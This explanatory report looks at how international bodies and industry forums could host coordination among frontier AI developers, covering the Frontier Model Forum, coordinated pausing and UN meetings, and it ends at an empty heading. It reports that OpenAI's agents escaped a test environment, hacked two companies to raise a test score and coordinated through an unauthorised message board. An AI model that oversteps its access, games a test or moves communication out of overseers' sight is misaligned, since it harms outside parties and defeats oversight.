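# How international organisations could host dialogue among frontier AI developers and keep their research open

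## Frontier AI developers and the kinds of international body proposed for them

A frontier AI developer is a company or laboratory that builds AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Only a few firms fit this description, most of them American or Chinese. Since 2023, researchers, politicians and some of the firms' own founders have proposed international bodies that would host talks among these developers, check what they are doing, open their research to outsiders, or run a laboratory on behalf of many countries.

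All of the proposals face the same difficulty. A developer that slows down or gives away its methods alone expects a rival to overtake it, and a government that holds its own developers back expects another country to benefit. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, warned that the geopolitical rewards of AI may put states off regulating it adequately, and noted that opponents of regulation were already appealing to national competitiveness. In August the technology writer Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, described something of a lull in the race and compared it with the yellow flag in Formula 1, under which drivers must slow down and may not overtake. Siegler admitted that the comparison breaks down. Unlike racing drivers, who are all bound by the same rule, AI developers had no formal agreement to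 pause or slow down.

### The frontier in December 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI lead the frontier developers, with Google close behind. In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, an aggregate score that the research group Epoch AI compiles. In an earlier issue, Mantell and Stewart (2026) put Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 166 in October. By late November, the commentator Parekh (2026), in *AI*, was describing the frontier as a race between Anthropic and OpenAI, level on 174.

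Chinese companies lead in a different category, open-weight models, as Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) noted when the Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, the numbers learned in training, and use them to run the model. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open models trail the frontier by taking an open model's score on a common index and finding the first date on which a publicly available closed model reached it. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier.

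Most other measures give a longer lag than Kimi's. Epoch AI put the average at four months in early 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and placed it about eight months behind. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measures only cybersecurity skills. These comparisons cover models that the public can use. Laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private, as Raschka points out, so the gap between the best open model and the best model in existence is probably larger than these estimates.

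A developer's position depends heavily on compute, meaning the specialised chips that train and run AI models and the calculations done on them. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10% to China. A developer's position also depends on algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that give more capability from the same computing power. Ho and colleagues cited estimates, now more than three years old, that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years, drawing on work about both better algorithms and cheaper chips. The difference between chips and methods matters in practice to an international body, because an inspector has a chance of finding chips, which somebody has to buy, house and power, while a method can cross a border in a paper or in an engineer's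 head.

The goal that worries people most is superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. An isolated project tries to build superintelligence without sharing anything with others, though everyone may know it exists. A covert project is an isolated project whose builders hide its existence or its computing from other states. A company that trains its models privately, in data centres anyone can photograph, is isolated but not covert. Governments can bargain with such a company, but they would first have to find a covert project.

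### Openness by degrees

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Bostrom described openness as "a vector with multiple dimensions that each admits of degrees". A developer can disclose, to varying degrees, its source code, its science (algorithms and research insights), its data, its safety techniques, what its systems can do and how fast it expects them to improve, or its goals and governance. Bostrom considered the leading companies of the time highly but not maximally open, since their researchers regularly presented new work at conferences and sometimes released the code. As an example of much greater openness, Bostrom imagined webcams and microphones running all day in the laboratory, so that outsiders could follow research conversations and management meetings.

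Bostrom's list omits model weights, which should now be added. A developer can release weights while keeping much else secret. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which came with the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definitions in this field, asks of open source AI. A developer can also publish its methods and withhold the weights. Someone with the weights can run the current model, while someone with the methods and enough compute can try to build the next one. Bostrom judged that different forms of openness have different effects on safety and competition, so a proposal to "open up AI" means little unless it specifies which form.

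Who receives the material also matters. Publication makes research available to everyone, including those who share nothing in return. Mozilla describes a Swiss public consortium that released the weights, data and training code of a national model. Under sharing among members, only participants see each other's research. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, describes one proposed example, Miotti's Multilateral AGI Consortium (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities). The consortium would run the world's only advanced AI facility and release a breakthrough only once its researchers had shown it to be safe. An isolated project can use anything that others publish, but it gets nothing from sharing among members unless the research is stolen or leaked.

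### Four models from 2023

Most later discussion of international bodies for AI refers to Ho and colleagues, eleven authors from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities. They listed eight functions such a body might perform, from supporting safety research to controlling inputs such as chips, and found that existing institutions performed few of them. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, and the G7 had begun to build consensus, and standards organisations had started work on technical norms. American, Japanese and Dutch export controls restricted sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Ho and colleagues sketched four models to fill the gaps, but did not claim this was the best way to group the functions.

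A Commission on Frontier AI would develop an expert consensus on the opportunities and risks of advanced AI. Its main precedent is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments without prescribing policy. Ho and colleagues doubt that there is enough science to assess. The IPCC's most recent assessment at the time had 234 authors from 66 countries and drew on 14,000 papers, and research on the risks of advanced AI was thin by comparison. They also fear that the commission would be politicised if governments nominated its experts, as they do for the IPCC, because the field is not settled enough to protect those experts from their governments' interests. Bak-Coleman and colleagues, cited by the Institute for Law & AI, object that climate scientists have rich data, whereas people who study digital technologies often cannot get the data they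 need. A commission would therefore need some openness from developers before it could do its job.

An Advanced AI Governance Organisation would set safety standards, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. Precedents for monitoring vary in how intrusive they are. Under the Paris Agreement on climate, countries report on themselves. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the Financial Action Task Force, which works against money laundering, check whether countries have adopted good rules and in some cases whether they enforce them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear facilities, and the rough equivalent for AI would be to detect and inspect large data centres.

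Ho and colleagues raise several doubts about this approach. International standard-setting is slow, and a model that was at the frontier a year ago is already outdated and widely available. With billions of people already using AI, it is hard to decide which systems are dangerous enough to regulate. States may also refuse to join because they suspect others of cheating in secret or fear that inspectors will pass secrets to an adversary. As one inducement, Ho and colleagues suggest that countries could refuse AI imports from uncertified places, just as they close their airspace to flights from places that lack ICAO certification. This would hurt a company that depends on exports but have much less effect on an isolated project with nothing to sell.

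The third model, a Frontier AI Collaborative, would be a partnership of governments and companies that develops or buys advanced AI and gives more countries access to it. Precedents include Gavi, which brings vaccines to poor countries, and the IAEA's bank of nuclear fuel. The paper raises two doubts about this proposal. The first is that access to advanced AI does little for a country that lacks the infrastructure and training to use it. The second, which is harder to solve, is that the most capable systems are general-purpose, so a body that spreads their benefits may also spread dangerous capabilities. The paper also suggests, speculatively, that the Collaborative could ease the fear of falling behind. Governments could offer access as a reward for accepting common rules, and a neutral coalition with strong AI of its own would make it less disastrous for any one country to lose the race.

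The fourth model, an AI Safety Project, would gather leading researchers and give them compute, engineers and access to the developers' models to find ways of making AI reliable and harder to misuse. The precedents are CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and ITER, the international fusion experiment. Ho and colleagues worry that the project would draw safety researchers away from the companies, where they work close to the systems they are trying to make safe. They seem more worried about access. Companies know that a visiting researcher might copy a model's weights, imitate the model from its outputs, or learn enough about its design to rebuild it. Part of the answer is that different research needs different access. Outsiders can design tests of a model's behaviour while using it remotely, as a customer would. Studying a model's internal workings requires the weights, though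 not necessarily those of the newest model. Ho and colleagues propose that the project publish its safety findings, and that member states own its commercially valuable inventions or receive cheap licences to them.

### What other proposals add

None of the four models is mainly meant to get rivals talking to each other. The Commission convenes experts, and the other three bodies depend on an existing agreement. A review by the Institute for Law & AI sorts 49 proposals into seven models, with a separate one for political consensus-building. Its examples are the G7, the G20 and the yearly climate conferences. Such forums let states look for compromises and settle on informal norms while a treaty is still out of reach. According to the review, a broad forum is slow and may agree only on the minimum that everyone can accept, while a narrow one moves faster but may leave out China, one of the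 two countries that matter most.

The review also treats enforcement as a separate model, whereas Ho and colleagues include monitoring in their Governance Organisation. Bodies of this type would rely on bans, licences, export controls, registers of chips and inspections. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) recounts the best-known proposal, in which three founders of OpenAI called for an "IAEA for superintelligence efforts" in the spring of 2023. The IAEA's history suggests that such a body would develop slowly. Governments founded it in 1957, and it adopted its first safeguards document in 1961. It took a leading part in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons only with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, and it gained stronger powers of verification in 1997.

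Two more ideas in the review have no counterpart among the four. One is an emergency body that would warn governments of an incident and coordinate the response, much as a 1986 convention obliges countries to give early notice of a nuclear accident. Its weakness is that it acts after a dangerous system is already in use. The other is a joint project with a monopoly. Miotti's consortium is an example, because it comes with a worldwide ban on training other systems above a set amount of compute. The precedent for such schemes is the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put nuclear activities under the control of a single international authority. Dewey proposed something similar for hazardous AI development but conceded that it might be politically impossible.

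The Institute for Law & AI found most proposals vague about the features an institution would need to work. Governments may never build a single body. The Carnegie Endowment expected a patchwork of overlapping institutions, and later events fit that forecast fairly well. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) places China's proposed organisation among fifteen AI governance instruments and institutions and sees in it the beginnings of a second centre of AI governance. In the countries that *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses, institutions and organisation are furthest along, while verification and compliance are among the weaker areas. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that international schemes to control compute are still concepts or in early negotiation, and that they depend on technical tools that do not yet exist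 in a form governments could rely on.

The proposals for frontier developers cover five functions. Convening brings developers together with each other and with governments. Reporting has them tell a common body about their models, tests and accidents. Verification lets the parties to an agreement check that others are keeping it without having to trust their word. Opening research lets fellow members or the public see a developer's work. Joint development moves that work into a laboratory that several countries own. Developers give up more roughly in that order, from a few days of their executives' time for convening to their business for joint development.

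## Forums run by developers and scientists

Convening requires the least from developers, and they can do it without a government. In July 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum to share safety practices and information about risks. According to *Publications*, the forum's list of its output, Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The same six companies were its members in May 2026.

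### How the Frontier Model Forum works

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit funded by its members' fees, and it does not lobby. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, runs it under a board of members' representatives, so the companies that pay for the Forum also supervise it. The Forum's membership rules define a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms all others that have been in wide use for at least a year. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best American models, would probably meet this definition, but none of the six members is Chinese. Elon Musk's xAI is not a member either.

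In March 2025 all members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement on what they may tell each other. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories: flaws in models, such as jailbreaks (inputs that get a model past its safeguards); threats, meaning who is trying to steal or tamper with a model and how; and "capabilities of concern", such as a model's ability to help someone build a biological weapon, attack computer systems or act on its own.

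The agreement also restricts how a recipient may use the information. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, all for safety or security, such as designing tests and fixing known weaknesses. A company that learns of a rival's new capability may build a test for it but may not use the information to improve its own product. None of the three categories covers how a company trained its model, how much compute it plans to buy or when it will release the next one, all of which developers would need to tell each other if they wanted to slow down together.

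The exchanges are confidential. In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to prepare guidance and test data on dual-use prompts, questions that could serve either honest research or an attack. In May the Forum added that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies, but it gave no figures or examples, so outsiders cannot check the claim. Its public output is easier to judge. By the end of July 2026 the Forum had published 18 issue briefs and five technical reports, on subjects from measuring training compute to the security of AI agents, and its AI Safety Fund had made several rounds of research grants.

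The agreement is voluntary, and the Forum's public accounts of it mention no penalty for a member that learns of a danger and keeps quiet. The Forum relies on trust instead. It argues that companies will share less if they fear that candour will expose them to regulators, lawsuits or competitors, and it wants governments to keep this kind of sharing separate from any legal duty to report accidents. This separation may well make members more candid with each other, but it also keeps the public from learning what they said.

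Rivals cooperate more readily against a common competitor. On 6 April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company Alphabet announced that they would use the Forum to share information about industrial espionage linked to China. *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a brief from the Washington think tank FDD, calls the plan a strong first step. The Forum says it wants to extend sharing to other frontier companies, but a Chinese developer would have good reason to be wary of joining a body that its members use to catch Chinese companies copying their models.

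### What competition law lets rivals agree

The Forum stresses that its exchanges comply with antitrust law. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition and makes them void. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits unreasonable restraints of trade. Developers can warn each other about a jailbreak without restricting anyone's business, but an agreement to stop training a model might restrict competition.

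In 2023 Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, worked out what such an agreement could look like. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and holds back similar models.
3. The other developers hear of the failure and stop work on similar models too.
4. Investigators find out why the model failed, and the developer adds safeguards.
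5. Work resumes once the model meets a safety threshold, which might be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

The scheme would make the field less open. Developers would not publish related research during a pause. They would also have to keep the weights of frontier models private at all times, because nobody can restrict access to a model that people have already downloaded.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which carry different legal risks. Under *voluntary pausing*, developers publish their test results, and public pressure pushes them to pause if a model fails. This is legally the safest arrangement between companies, provided that each one decides alone. But Alaga and Schuett warn that even discussing plans to pause with each other could break EU law. A developer could announce that its model had failed a test, but would be wise not to say that it would pause or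 to urge others to. Each company would then have to pause without any assurance that its rivals would too, and that assurance is the main reason for coordinating.

A *pausing agreement* supplies the assurance through a contract between the developers, with fines for breaking it. It also carries the greatest legal risk, since competitors would be agreeing to hold back their products. American courts may not accept the public benefit as a defence if they find the agreement anticompetitive. Alaga and Schuett suggest that each company instead sign separately with the Frontier Model Forum, which would make pausing a condition of membership. They imagine this would avoid the problem, though they say they are not antitrust experts. They may be wrong, because a court might treat six matching contracts as one agreement.

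With a *mutual auditor*, a single outside organisation tests all developers' models, tells the other developers when a model fails, and decides when work may restart. The developers do not need to exchange sensitive information or discuss their plans, which lowers the legal risk but may not remove it. The risk would rise if the developers voted on when to resume. Alaga and Schuett think this version comes close to the best balance between what is desirable and what is achievable. Its main weakness is that one auditor's judgement could cost a company billions of dollars.

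Under *pausing requirements*, the law obliges developers to test their models, and a regulator decides when they may resume after a pause. Companies would be obeying the law instead of making a deal with each other, so the antitrust problem should mostly disappear. But legislators would have to define "frontier AI model" and "dangerous capabilities" in terms that do not go out of date, and companies would lobby to weaken those definitions. Alaga and Schuett still want governments to adopt such requirements eventually.

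They admit that no empirical evidence yet supports the benefits they expect from pausing. They also thought the fear of China catching up during a pause was overblown, partly because Chinese companies had less incentive to build frontier models. That argument is weaker now that Moonshot is so close behind, and developers have more reason to worry about even a short pause.

### Talks between Chinese and Western scientists

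Academic scientists can discuss limits on AI with less legal risk than developers can, because they are not competitors agreeing to restrict their own products. The Safe AI Forum organises the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together senior researchers from China and the West. The researchers meet in person and issue joint statements. Participants include Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. The first three meetings took place in England in 2023 and in Beijing and Venice in 2024.

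The Beijing statement set red lines against developing AI that can copy or improve itself autonomously, seek power, deceive its creators, or enable people to build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. The Venice statement recommended an international body to bring national AI safety authorities together. Gardels reproduces the recommendations in full in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. The body would ensure that states adopt a minimum set of precautions, including a register of models and "tripwires", or warning signs that call for action. Developers of the most advanced systems would have to present a safety case, a reasoned argument showing that the chance of harm is low. The scientists also called for global funds for research on safety and verification, which should eventually grow to a third of what the world spends on AI research and development.

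It is hard to find a government or company decision that these talks changed. Gardels compares them with the Pugwash conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War from 1957 and influenced several arms-control treaties, including the Partial Test Ban Treaty and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Gardels co-founded the institute that hosted the Venice meeting and so has reason to present the AI dialogues favourably, but claims only that they produced a first consensus between leading scientists from East and West. The only clear influence was of one meeting on another, when the scientists in Venice built the red lines from Beijing into their plan for testing models.

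Gardels thinks the group is strong because its members know the technology and have no stake in selling it. Their independence also limits what they can deliver, because a professor who signs a statement cannot commit OpenAI or Moonshot to anything.

### Developers ask for coordination in 2026

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that on 4 June 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development. Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code, and warned that AI might be close to building its own successors without meaningful human oversight. It asked for the option of a slowdown that others would join, but did not offer to stop alone.

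The idea became more urgent on 21 July, when OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and broken into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, while trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. A week later, employees of several frontier developers published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It asks the US government to support "an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Automated AI development means AI doing the research that produces better AI. The statement does not ask anyone to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that many signatories did not want a pause, only the ability to arrange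 one later with the support of a third party.

The statement has gathered 1,386 signatures, including those of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive; the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI; and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, reproduces an early count, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, in which about 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The large majority at each company had not signed, so the statement's weight comes more from the seniority of its signatories than from their number. A copy of the list saved on the first day by akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier* shows that 267 of its 1,134 signatories were anonymous.

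OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that OpenAI had helped to shape its wording. thezvi noted that xAI was conspicuously missing. The statement asks for an international effort, but thezvi, Nolan and Axios name no Chinese employers. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI covered the statement in *OpenAI和Anthropic罕见联手* (闻乐, 2026), which described the companies' reluctance to slow down alone as a prisoner's dilemma.

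On 4 September the New York State Assembly (2026) published a letter in which the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged all frontier laboratories to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately, without waiting for the federal government. This is close to the pausing agreement that Alaga and Schuett thought legally risky, and a letter from state lawmakers does not protect the laboratories from federal antitrust law.

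Eight days later, Amodei published an essay calling for developers to slow the pace at which they improve their models. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that he feared a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. To address the legal obstacle, he asked Washington for a narrow antitrust waiver so that competitors could discuss safety. Governments would have to permit these talks but not join them. Democratic countries would agree on safety standards among themselves and then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic also promised to admit outside evaluators on its own initiative, with the same access as employees. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the evaluators would get desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they find.

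The replies came quickly. Altman agreed "that we need to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would give outside evaluators the same kind of access. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, thought the details needed refining but that the "direction is correct", according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). Only Altman made a specific commitment, which was about evaluators, and none of the three named a speed or a date.

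On 30 November Amodei published a second essay. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. Amodei now wanted laws that would block the training or release of models above certain levels of capability unless safety had improved to match. He still rejected a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build AI first.

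Hours later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed capping how far AI may exceed human intelligence and raising the cap as confidence in safety methods grew. They wanted common standards so that cautious companies would not lose out to careless ones. 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后OpenAI也呼吁放缓AI发展* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site Phoenix, pointed out that their plan had few details and no role for government.

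### Charges of self-interest

Critics suspected that the companies wanted protection from competition. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that Amodei's September essay made the case for stopping open source and concentrating economic and technological power in Anthropic. Others have accused supporters of AI regulation of exaggerating the dangers to advertise their products, or of seeking regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit.

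O'Callahan (2026), one of the signatories, responded to critics in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*. O'Callahan knows some of the other signatories, believes they are sincere, and suspects that critics look for hidden motives partly because the alternative is frightening. This is a fair reply to the charge of hype but a much weaker one to the charge of capture, since a sincere person can still support a rule that happens to favour their employer. For example, Anthropic's policy chief, Sarah Heck, responded to the September essay by calling for a ban on selling the most advanced chips to China, which would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors whatever the motive.

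Anthropic and OpenAI can both point to delays they have already accepted. OpenAI says it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable model in September, and that this put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Both accounts come from the companies themselves, though, and OpenAI may have needed to pause anyway after a series of security incidents. Anthropic announced its six-week delay eleven days after a stock market debut that raised $81 billion, which made the delay easier to absorb than it would have been for a smaller company.

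Alaga and Schuett foresaw that a developer in the lead could trigger a pause dishonestly to hold its competitors back. They propose letting outside researchers see how the tests work and protecting whistleblowers. Both measures depend on some openness, so companies that ask for coordination have a reason to open up first.

Other critics think the companies are asking for too little. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that warns of human extinction from AI, thought the July statement played down the danger. He argued that the authorities would immediately close a bridge if engineers disagreed this badly about its safety.

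### What developers need an outside host for

Developers cannot exempt themselves from competition law. A waiver from the US government would cover only American law, and most of these companies also do business in Europe. Constantin reports that the European Union abolished individual exemptions from its competition rules in 2004. The only soft protection it has since introduced for standards agreed between competitors concerns sustainability. The talks Amodei wants could therefore be lawful in the United States but still carry a legal risk in the European Union.

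Developers also lack a shared measure of the capabilities they would be limiting. OpenAI suggested basing capability thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses some of the gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published results also come from private code, so rivals cannot check them. A neutral body could hold a common test and run it on every developer's models, much as the mutual auditor would. Experts told Nolan that the laboratories want neutral, government-backed guidance for verifying a slowdown and holding every company to the same rules, although the verification methods are still immature.

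Even a clear rule would be hard for the companies to enforce on their own. Under a private contract, a developer with a very profitable model could resume work, pay the fine and accept the damage to its reputation. Alaga and Schuett suggest making the fines large and tying them to revenue, or having cloud providers cut off developers' computing power during a pause. But they doubt that developers would sign a binding agreement, and they think democratic institutions should take part in any decision about a serious threat to the public.

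A further problem is that the Frontier Model Forum can set conditions for its six members but not for outside companies such as xAI and Moonshot. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI and signed the July statement, argued that coordination could start with just the United States and China, because many other countries would follow a commitment by those two. Only the two governments can make such a commitment, though developers can prepare its technical terms.

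## Forums hosted by the United Nations and groups of governments

In 2026 governments invited frontier AI developers to address the UN Security Council, have lunch with the leaders of the G7 and sign a declaration in Paris. Developers could also register for a new UN forum that is open to every country. The companies had a different role at each meeting, and none of the meetings produced binding rules for them.

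### The UN Global Dialogue and its scientific panel

The UN General Assembly set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025, as member states had agreed to do a year earlier in the Global Digital Compact. The Dialogue is open to every government, as well as to companies, academics and civil society groups. The UN's website for the event, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, describes it as a platform for discussing international cooperation and sharing "best practices and lessons learned". The Dialogue cannot make rules for states or companies, and each session ends with a summary by its co-chairs rather than a negotiated agreement.

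The first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, describe it as the first international AI forum to seat all 193 member states alongside companies, researchers and civil society. A five-minute speech from each member state would take up about sixteen hours of a two-day session.

The agenda was also broad, covering AI's opportunities, the gap between countries with and without AI, safety, and human rights. In the six months before the session, the organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (helping countries develop and use AI themselves) first. Most other groups put safety first. A forum accountable to 193 governments will therefore probably spend much of its time on access to AI, which matters a lot to most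 of them but does little to help a handful of developers agree on limits.

Tanner and colleagues also summarise a 23 July discussion about the summer's meetings, which took place under a rule that keeps speakers anonymous. Several participants thought the Geneva talks had gone fairly well, and more than one saw them as the first real chance for governments of the Global South to shape AI governance. Others found the talks abstract and could not see what they would lead to. The General Assembly has authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

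The Dialogue draws on the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which presented its first annual report in Geneva. The Panel has a three-year remit and 40 members from all five UN regions. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. The Panel is the closest equivalent so far to the expert commission that Ho and colleagues proposed in 2023.

According to the Panel's report, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. The length of the software tasks that AI agents can handle is doubling roughly every four to seven months, while reliable ways of controlling the agents lag behind. The report also says that policymakers need evidence before they act, but that it may be too late by the time the evidence is clear.

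The co-chairs chose not to make policy recommendations because they thought recommendations would politicise the Panel's work. Ho and colleagues had feared the same thing. Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three co-authors still argued in Tech Policy Press that the preliminary report does not establish the Panel's independence.

The Panel can at least respond faster than an annual report would allow. OpenAI's agents escaped in July, and the Panel published a brief on the escape in September, which was quick for the UN. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), the brief described how the agents had coordinated through an unauthorised message board. But the Panel can only assess what it can find out, and participants in the July discussion complained that outsiders see little of how frontier laboratories manage risk internally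 beyond what the laboratories choose to publish.

### The Security Council meeting of 23 September

Unlike the Dialogue, the Security Council can make decisions that bind every UN member. The United States and China are among the five of its fifteen members that can veto a resolution. The Council had already discussed AI at an open debate in September 2025, where speakers called the technology a "double-edged sword", according to the UN's account, *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’*. According to the Center on International Cooperation, the 2026 meeting was the first to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control.

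France called the meeting while it held the rotating presidency of the UN Security Council. It argued that AI makes it easier to obtain expertise in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry that has both peaceful and harmful uses, and that AI therefore falls under the Council's responsibility for peace and security. The meeting was a briefing, in which members listen to invited speakers and do not vote.

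In *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), China's state news agency, Xinhua, set out what each guest wanted:

- **Yoshua Bengio** asked for a common definition of AI incidents, a shared way of reporting them, and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. He named three threats that no country can contain alone: catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control.
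- **Sam Altman** of OpenAI wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, and rapid systems for reporting incidents. He also asked for secure channels through which governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts could warn each other of new vulnerabilities. Companies, he said, should not build a system without strong evidence that they can align it, monitor it and keep it safe.
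- **Dario Amodei** of Anthropic proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He wanted states to be able to assess frontier models and verify each other's commitments. He also asked for global standards for testing models, and for a system of notification when an incident affects global security.

All three wanted governments to hear about incidents sooner. Only Amodei asked for a way to verify commitments, and his proposed ban would depend on trust without one. Both chief executives had called for slower development earlier that month, but Xinhua's summary of their speeches does not mention a slowdown or a permanent forum for developers.

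The fourth guest, Clément Delangue, runs Hugging Face, the AI model-sharing platform that OpenAI's agents had hacked. He wanted companies to be required to share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an AI agent did. Delangue saw unequal access to powerful AI, rather than powerful AI itself, as the greatest danger. He objected to companies keeping ever more capable systems "entirely behind closed doors" and argued for wider use of open-source tools. The Council heard his request for far more openness alongside two requests from companies that keep the weights of their best models private.

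No Chinese developer appears among the speakers. Zhang (2026), in *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting*, cited a Reuters report that DeepSeek and Moonshot were expected to brief the Council. But 尚 and 谭 (2026), in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, Xinhua's Chinese-language account of the meeting, list only Bengio, Altman, Amodei and Delangue as invited speakers. If the two Chinese companies had spoken, governments could have heard American and Chinese developers answer the same questions at one meeting.

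The members then disagreed. France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, urged states to make rules together within the UN. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said that the executives "are telling us in stark terms that it cannot be left to them" (Associated Press, in AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN*, 2026). The United States opposed new global structures. Russia's deputy ambassador, Alexander Lepkin, wanted each state to decide its own controls, and said that any dialogue must be intergovernmental and rest on consensus. Taken literally, Lepkin's conditions would exclude developers from the dialogue and let any one government block an agreement, which Russia can already do in the Council with its veto.

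### Guterres's call for a framework within a year

Two months later, at a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent and credible oversight. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports his suggestion that countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. He also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses so that countries could learn from one another, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

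A secretary-general can only ask member states to create a framework. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to keep up the pressure for almost all of the year before the deadline. The obvious place to negotiate is the second session of the Global Dialogue in May 2027, about halfway to the deadline. However, the Dialogue exists for discussion, and its two days would give 193 countries very little time to agree on a testing regime.

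The Barbados summit also showed that smaller countries want more than protection from a global framework. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said that participants supported an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. They also proposed regional pools of AI chips to give countries a basic level of computing power, and the summit's closing text called for more investment in AI capacity in the Global South. Governments without frontier developers have little to offer in exchange for a promise of restraint except their support for the rules, and they may reasonably expect access to AI in return.

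### The AI summits and the G7 at Évian

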